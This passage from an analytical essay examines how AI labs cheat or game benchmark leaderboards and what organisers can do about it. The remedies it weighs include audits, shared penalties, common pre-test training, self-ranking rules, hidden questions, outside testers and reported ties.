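| B cheats, and nobody gets a forfeited prize | $24.0 million | $30.0 million |
| B cheats, and a forfeited prize passes to the other lab unless an audit catches it too | $54.4 million | $42.0 million |

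If nobody gets the forfeited prize, lab A does best by doing whatever lab B does. Both labs may stay honest, or both may cheat because each expects the other to. Ruling out mutual cheating takes an audit rate above 52%, but 34% is enough if the prize passes to the other lab.

When a leaderboard removes a model because its lab cheated, every model below it moves up a place. But if the cheating comes to light weeks after the launch, the runner-up doesn't get the publicity that the cheating lab received. Quick audits therefore matter more for an AI leaderboard than for a contest that can hold back its prize money until it has checked the entries.

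Curry and Mongrain also recommend monitoring the winner more than the loser, and giving prizes to contestants who don't win. In the example, suppose the winner gets $75 million and the loser $25 million, instead of the winner getting the full $100 million. If a contestant caught cheating in either place forfeits its share, the necessary audit rate falls from 34% to 21%. However, the split also halves the gap between the prizes, which halves the reward for real improvement.

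### Finding out who cheated

Stowe and Gilpatric found that leaders and followers respond differently to audits, which is one reason to consider whom to audit. Wu and Bayer review two other results in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025). Gilpatric found in 2011 that auditing either every contestant or none deters cheating better than auditing each one at random. Ryvkin found in 2013 that the enforcement needed to stop doping can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as the number of contestants grows. Harsher penalties are especially useful in large contests because they lower the required testing rate.

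A contest's organiser could also ask the loser whether the winner cheated. *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) models two contestants and a controller who can test the winner at a cost. Without whistleblowing, the contestants sometimes cheat and the controller sometimes tests. The controller can't credibly promise to test every time, because if the promise stopped the cheating, there would be no reason to pay for the tests.

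In the second version, the controller first asks the loser whether the winner cheated, and tests the winner only if the loser says yes. If cheating always beats honesty, a loser who cheated knows that the winner must have cheated too. With suitable rewards and punishments, only a loser who cheated says yes. Berentsen and his co-authors find that asking the loser first reduces testing, and also reduces cheating when punishments are large enough.

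The scheme would probably work less well on a noisy leaderboard. If a lab in the two-lab example initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival cheated, then after losing it should raise that estimate to 68% if it cheated itself, or 60% if it was honest. A cheating loser knows hardly any more than an honest one, so its accusation is of little use to the organiser. Staff who saw what happened are a better source, as LeCun's remarks about Llama 4 suggest.

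### Who bears the penalty

In May 2015, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58% on ImageNet, ahead of Google's 4.82%. ImageNet's organisers allowed each team to submit two sets of results a week to their test server. In June they announced that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. They asked Baidu not to use the server for 12 months. Baidu apologised and dismissed the head of the team.

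Luck alone probably explains little of Baidu's lead. The test set had 100,000 images, so an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If all 200 entries had been equally good, with independent noise, the best would have scored only about 0.18 points better than average. The team could have gained more by using each result to adjust the next entry. The organisers could prove the violation because every submission went through their server, but organisers generally have no such record of a lab's training data.

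Baidu lost access to the server, and one of its employees lost his job. Wu and Bayer study what happens when the penalty falls on different members of a team. In their experiment, 248 people played in teams made up of a contestant and a manager. The contestant chose how much effort to put in and got two thirds of the team's winnings. The manager put in no effort and got the rest. Each said whether the team should cheat, and the computer followed one of their answers, picked at random. Cheating doubled the effectiveness of the contestant's effort, and an audit caught it 25% of the time.

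The prize was 90 points, and the fine was 55 or 65. Either the contestant paid the whole fine, or the manager paid a third of it.

| Fine | Who paid | Contestants who chose to cheat | Managers who chose to cheat | Overall | Predicted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Contestant | 41.7% | 80.3% | 61.0% | 50% |
| 65 | Both | 50.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 25% |
| 55 | Contestant | 44.6% | 80.1% | 62.4% | 50% |
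| 55 | Both | 62.3% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 75% |

When only contestants paid the fine, four in five managers chose to cheat. Sharing the fine made managers more careful and contestants less careful. With the high fine, the overall cheating rate fell under sharing. The estimated drop in the last ten rounds was 11 percentage points, though chance could produce a drop that large about 7% of the time. With the low fine, theory predicted that sharing would increase cheating, but cheating stayed about the same. Sharing also didn't clearly increase cheating in two further groups with a fine of 40.

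In an AI lab, executives are more like the managers in this experiment, and the engineers who train the model are more like the contestants. If only engineers risk their jobs, an executive who wants first place has little reason to ask how the team reached it. A ban on the whole company affects both groups, but executives may care less about it than about a personal penalty.

Courts and regulators could impose larger penalties than a leaderboard can, and they have acted on similar claims about other products. Buyers of Samsung's Galaxy S4 sued over software that sped up the phone when it detected certain benchmark programs, and Samsung settled in 2019 with a $2.8 million fund for buyers. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial-recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The company agreed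 to stop making such claims without proper tests.

No AI lab seems to have faced a judgment or settlement over a language model's benchmark score. Consumer law would not cover most gaming, because a lab that trains its model on a test's format, or picks the best of 27 versions, can report the resulting score truthfully. Organisers have to change the test to address gaming that breaks no rule.

### Giving every model the same preparation

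One proposal is tune-before-test, also called train-before-test, in which the organiser trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues introduced the method to correct past comparisons. Chen and colleagues show that announcing it in advance can also change what labs do.

An organiser can weaken the incentive to game a benchmark by supplying the early practice questions, because practice has diminishing returns. The first few questions teach a model the format and raise its score quickly, while the ten-thousandth adds very little. A lab that wants to pass a rival must then spend more on each extra point. In the two-effort model, this raises the cost of benchmark-specific effort without changing the reward for real improvement. With a $100 million prize gap, a tenfold rise in that cost would cut gaming from 7.1 points to 0.7.

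In Chen and her co-authors' WinoGrande example, 3,000 steps of common training (24,000 examples) raise the extra training needed to change the order of two models from 18 steps to at least 384,668, or about three million examples. The larger figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, since nobody trained a model for that long. Its exact value means little, but the extra training needed clearly rises a great deal.

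Much less common training might be enough to stop the arms race. Chen and colleagues work through a case in which moving up a place is worth as much to a lab as 1,000 steps cost. Passing the model above takes about 14 steps, so the prize is worth about 73 times the cost of overtaking. The stabilising amount of common training grows roughly as the cube root of that ratio:

73^0.33 ≈ 4 steps

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it is a rough guide at best. It also assumes, as the just-overtake game does, that the stronger model gains at least as much from practice as the weaker one. If that holds and overtaking costs a lab more than it brings at every rank, the game has a stable outcome, which it otherwise lacks, and no lab games the benchmark.

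Zhang and colleagues provide the evidence that the resulting rankings are better. They compared 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. With ordinary testing, two benchmarks on average put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. After common training, they agreed on about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering test that had ranked models quite differently from the other benchmarks, now ranked them similarly.

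Agreement between rankings does not prove that they are correct. After the common training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it rose with the computing power used to train the model. The method may therefore mostly sort models by size. However, a base model's skill at predicting ordinary text, measured before the common training, already predicted its later rank well, which suggests that the training revealed an existing difference between the models. The team also left out six benchmarks with odd results, such as no improvement in over a fifth of the models, and tested only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

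Choosing the practice material is also difficult. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave one small Qwen model 1,000 practice examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source. Many newer benchmarks have no practice set.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer, to teach the model the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times, and training rewards its most common answer to each. The choice of starting question changed the result by less than one point. To check that the models weren't just adapting to the questions they were trained on, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of the test and scored them on the other half. The results were nearly the same.

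With this method, specialised mathematics models lost almost all of their lead of about 27 percentage points over their 7-billion-parameter base model. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. The method therefore seems to distinguish at least some real improvement from familiarity with the task.

Closed models are the main obstacle, because an organiser can't train a model without access to it. An organiser could use the services some labs sell for training their models on a customer's data, but the lab would see the practice data and control the training. It would be safer for an outside tester to supervise the training on the lab's own computers. Organisers could also put the same worked examples into every model's instructions, which needs no special access, though nobody seems to have shown that this removes the advantage of earlier practice.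 Zhang and his co-authors put the responsibility on the labs and argue that the method gives them a reason to make their models easier to train.

Cost is another problem. The study of 61 models needed 1,464 trained models, each chosen from runs at three learning rates. Training an agent on long programming tasks would cost far more than training a small model on multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues reply that if benchmarks agree more, organisers need fewer of them.

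The method also serves a different purpose from an ordinary leaderboard. In the plain-language account *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) says that direct scores are for people who want to use a model as it is, while the new rankings are for people who will train it further. Most customers are in the first group. The researchers run their own leaderboard, but no major one seems to have adopted the method.

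### Making labs choose in advance

You-Rank-We-Rank, the rule proposed by Hays and colleagues, deals with labs that enter several copies of a model and benefit from the luckiest one. Each lab has to submit an order of its own models. The site calculates ratings from votes as usual, and then lowers any model that outscored one its own lab had placed above it:

final score = lowest rating among the model itself and those its lab placed above it

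Cohere's two copies of the same model were rated 1,069 and 1,052. Under this rule, both scores would stand if the lab had put the luckier copy first, but both copies would score 1,052 if it had put the other first. The lab can't know which copy will be lucky, so on average its best score is the same as if it had entered only one. This holds even if the site doesn't know which models are copies.

In simulations based on Arena's ratings, extra copies brought almost no gain under this rule, although some models in the middle of the board rose by up to about two places. The overall ranking also became more accurate, because labs usually know something about which of their models are better. It stayed more accurate even when labs made many mistakes in ranking their own models.

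A lab may still have a reason to give a false order. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open one but has no chance of leading any board, while the open model could lead the open-weight board. If the lab puts the closed model first, an unluckily low rating for that model would also pull down the open one. Applying the rule separately on each board removes this incentive, but then two models may appear in opposite orders on different boards. Hays and colleagues also suggest ignoring a lab's order when the votes clearly contradict it.

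A lab could also enter copies one after another, placing each new one above the last until one scores well by chance. The rule would need to limit later changes to prevent this. It also doesn't stop a lab from tuning a model to please voters or choosing the best version in private tests. Arena's published policy doesn't include the rule. The machine-learning conference ICML has tried a similar one, in which authors rank their own papers to help correct reviewers' scores.

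A simpler rule is to cap the number of entries. Arena sets no fixed limit on private versions, although Singh and colleagues recommended a publicly disclosed limit, such as three per lab. With 3,000 votes for each version, a cap of three would cut the average gain from luck from 13 points to about 5. But the Baidu case shows that a cap needs checks on who owns each account. The Ladder, a rule that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, limits feedback instead. Contestants see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, so they don't learn about small lucky gains.

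### Hidden and renewed questions

Organisers have adopted hidden questions more widely than any of these schemes. CAISI, Gray Swan and AutomationBench all use private tasks. Others keep replacing their questions. Ganhotra cites LiveCodeBench as a response to the ageing of fixed coding tests. It collects new programming problems and records their dates, so testers can restrict a model's score to problems that appeared after its training.

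Keeping test questions hidden doesn't prevent labs from practicing on similar tasks, and the questions don't stay hidden for long when the model is closed. Evaluators usually have to send the questions to the lab's servers to test such a model, and then trust the lab not to keep them. Replacing the questions often limits the damage, but it costs money, and evaluators have to rerun old models before they can compare them with new ones.

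Keeping a test secret also makes its faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI was able to find serious faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because it could inspect every task, and outsiders could check the examples it gave. A lab that scores poorly on a hidden test cannot show that the test was wrong. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing retired questions or by letting an independent reviewer inspect the questions in confidence.

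No published study seems to have compared labs' training before and after a benchmark hid its questions, so it is unknown whether hidden tests have changed what labs do.

### Outside testers and audit trails

When an independent tester runs a benchmark, a lab no longer controls the test settings, the number of attempts or the scores reported for its rivals. In the September 2026 launches, labs reported the same score for Opus 5 on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs for all of them. They reported different scores for it on AutomationBench, where no single tester produced the figures.

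A leaderboard could accept only results produced by its own staff or an approved tester. Arena already works this way, because every model's score comes from votes on its site. The Llama 4 episode shows that the tester must also check that customers get the model that was tested. Outside testing doesn't remove the advantage of a model trained for the test, and it may come too late, since a lab can publish its own figures on launch day.

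Ganhotra argues for a broader requirement, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, the organiser would publish the results of its checks on the tasks, any requirements implicit in the hidden tests, the steps taken against leaked questions, and a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark. Labs would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

The second score would be the most useful for judging rank. If a model leads on the full set of 500 tasks but trails on the 300 clean ones, its lead is doubtful. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and later for SWE-bench Pro, it published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else could calculate this score.

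Practice in 2026 falls well short of this. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no rivals' scores and did not explain how OpenAI had checked the tasks. Developers also rarely disclose their training data. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only nine of the 30 developers it examined either reported how much of their test material was in their training data or released the data so that others could check.

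Open data let outsiders find the contamination in Soofi S, but it also exposed the project to criticism that a closed rival would have escaped. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a lab that cares about rank has a reason to avoid it. Leaderboard operators could change this by refusing to list any model without a report on the overlap between its training data and the benchmark, although they would still have to trust the lab's account of data that nobody else can see.

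### Reporting ties

All these rules leave the prize for a narrow win in place. A leaderboard could reduce that prize by giving models the same place when their scores are too close to separate. Suppose the two labs share the prize equally unless the gap between their scores is at least t points. When the labs are level, the value of one more point falls from ΔW·g(0) to

ΔW · g(t)

With 10 points of noise in each score, the usual 95% standard requires a gap of about 28 points between two scores. One more point is then worth about $0.4 million through rank instead of $2.8 million. In the two-effort model, gaming falls from 7.1 points to 1.0, and its share of all effort falls from 37% to 15%. Cheating that adds 10 points brings in about $5 million instead of $26 million.

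Real improvement also falls, from 12.1 points to 6.0, because the prize for rank rewarded that as well. As before, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much of the benefit to users a lab already collects through sales. The loss could be smaller if luck has heavy tails. Drugov and colleagues find that equal prizes for everyone who passes a standard produce the most effort in that case, whereas a single prize for the winner produces the most effort when luck follows a bell curve.

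Ties also shift some of the incentive to labs near the cutoff for a tie. For a lab that expects to finish 28 points behind, one more point is worth about $1.4 million, compared with $0.4 million under the ordinary ranking. Sorting models into fixed tiers creates a similar cutoff at the bottom of each tier.

Arena had stopped allowing ties by March 2026. It could easily bring them back, since it already publishes margins of error and would not need access to anyone's model. The change would help only if customers and journalists also stopped treating the first name in a tied group as the winner. Listing the group alphabetically and leaving out the decimal places would make that easier to achieve.
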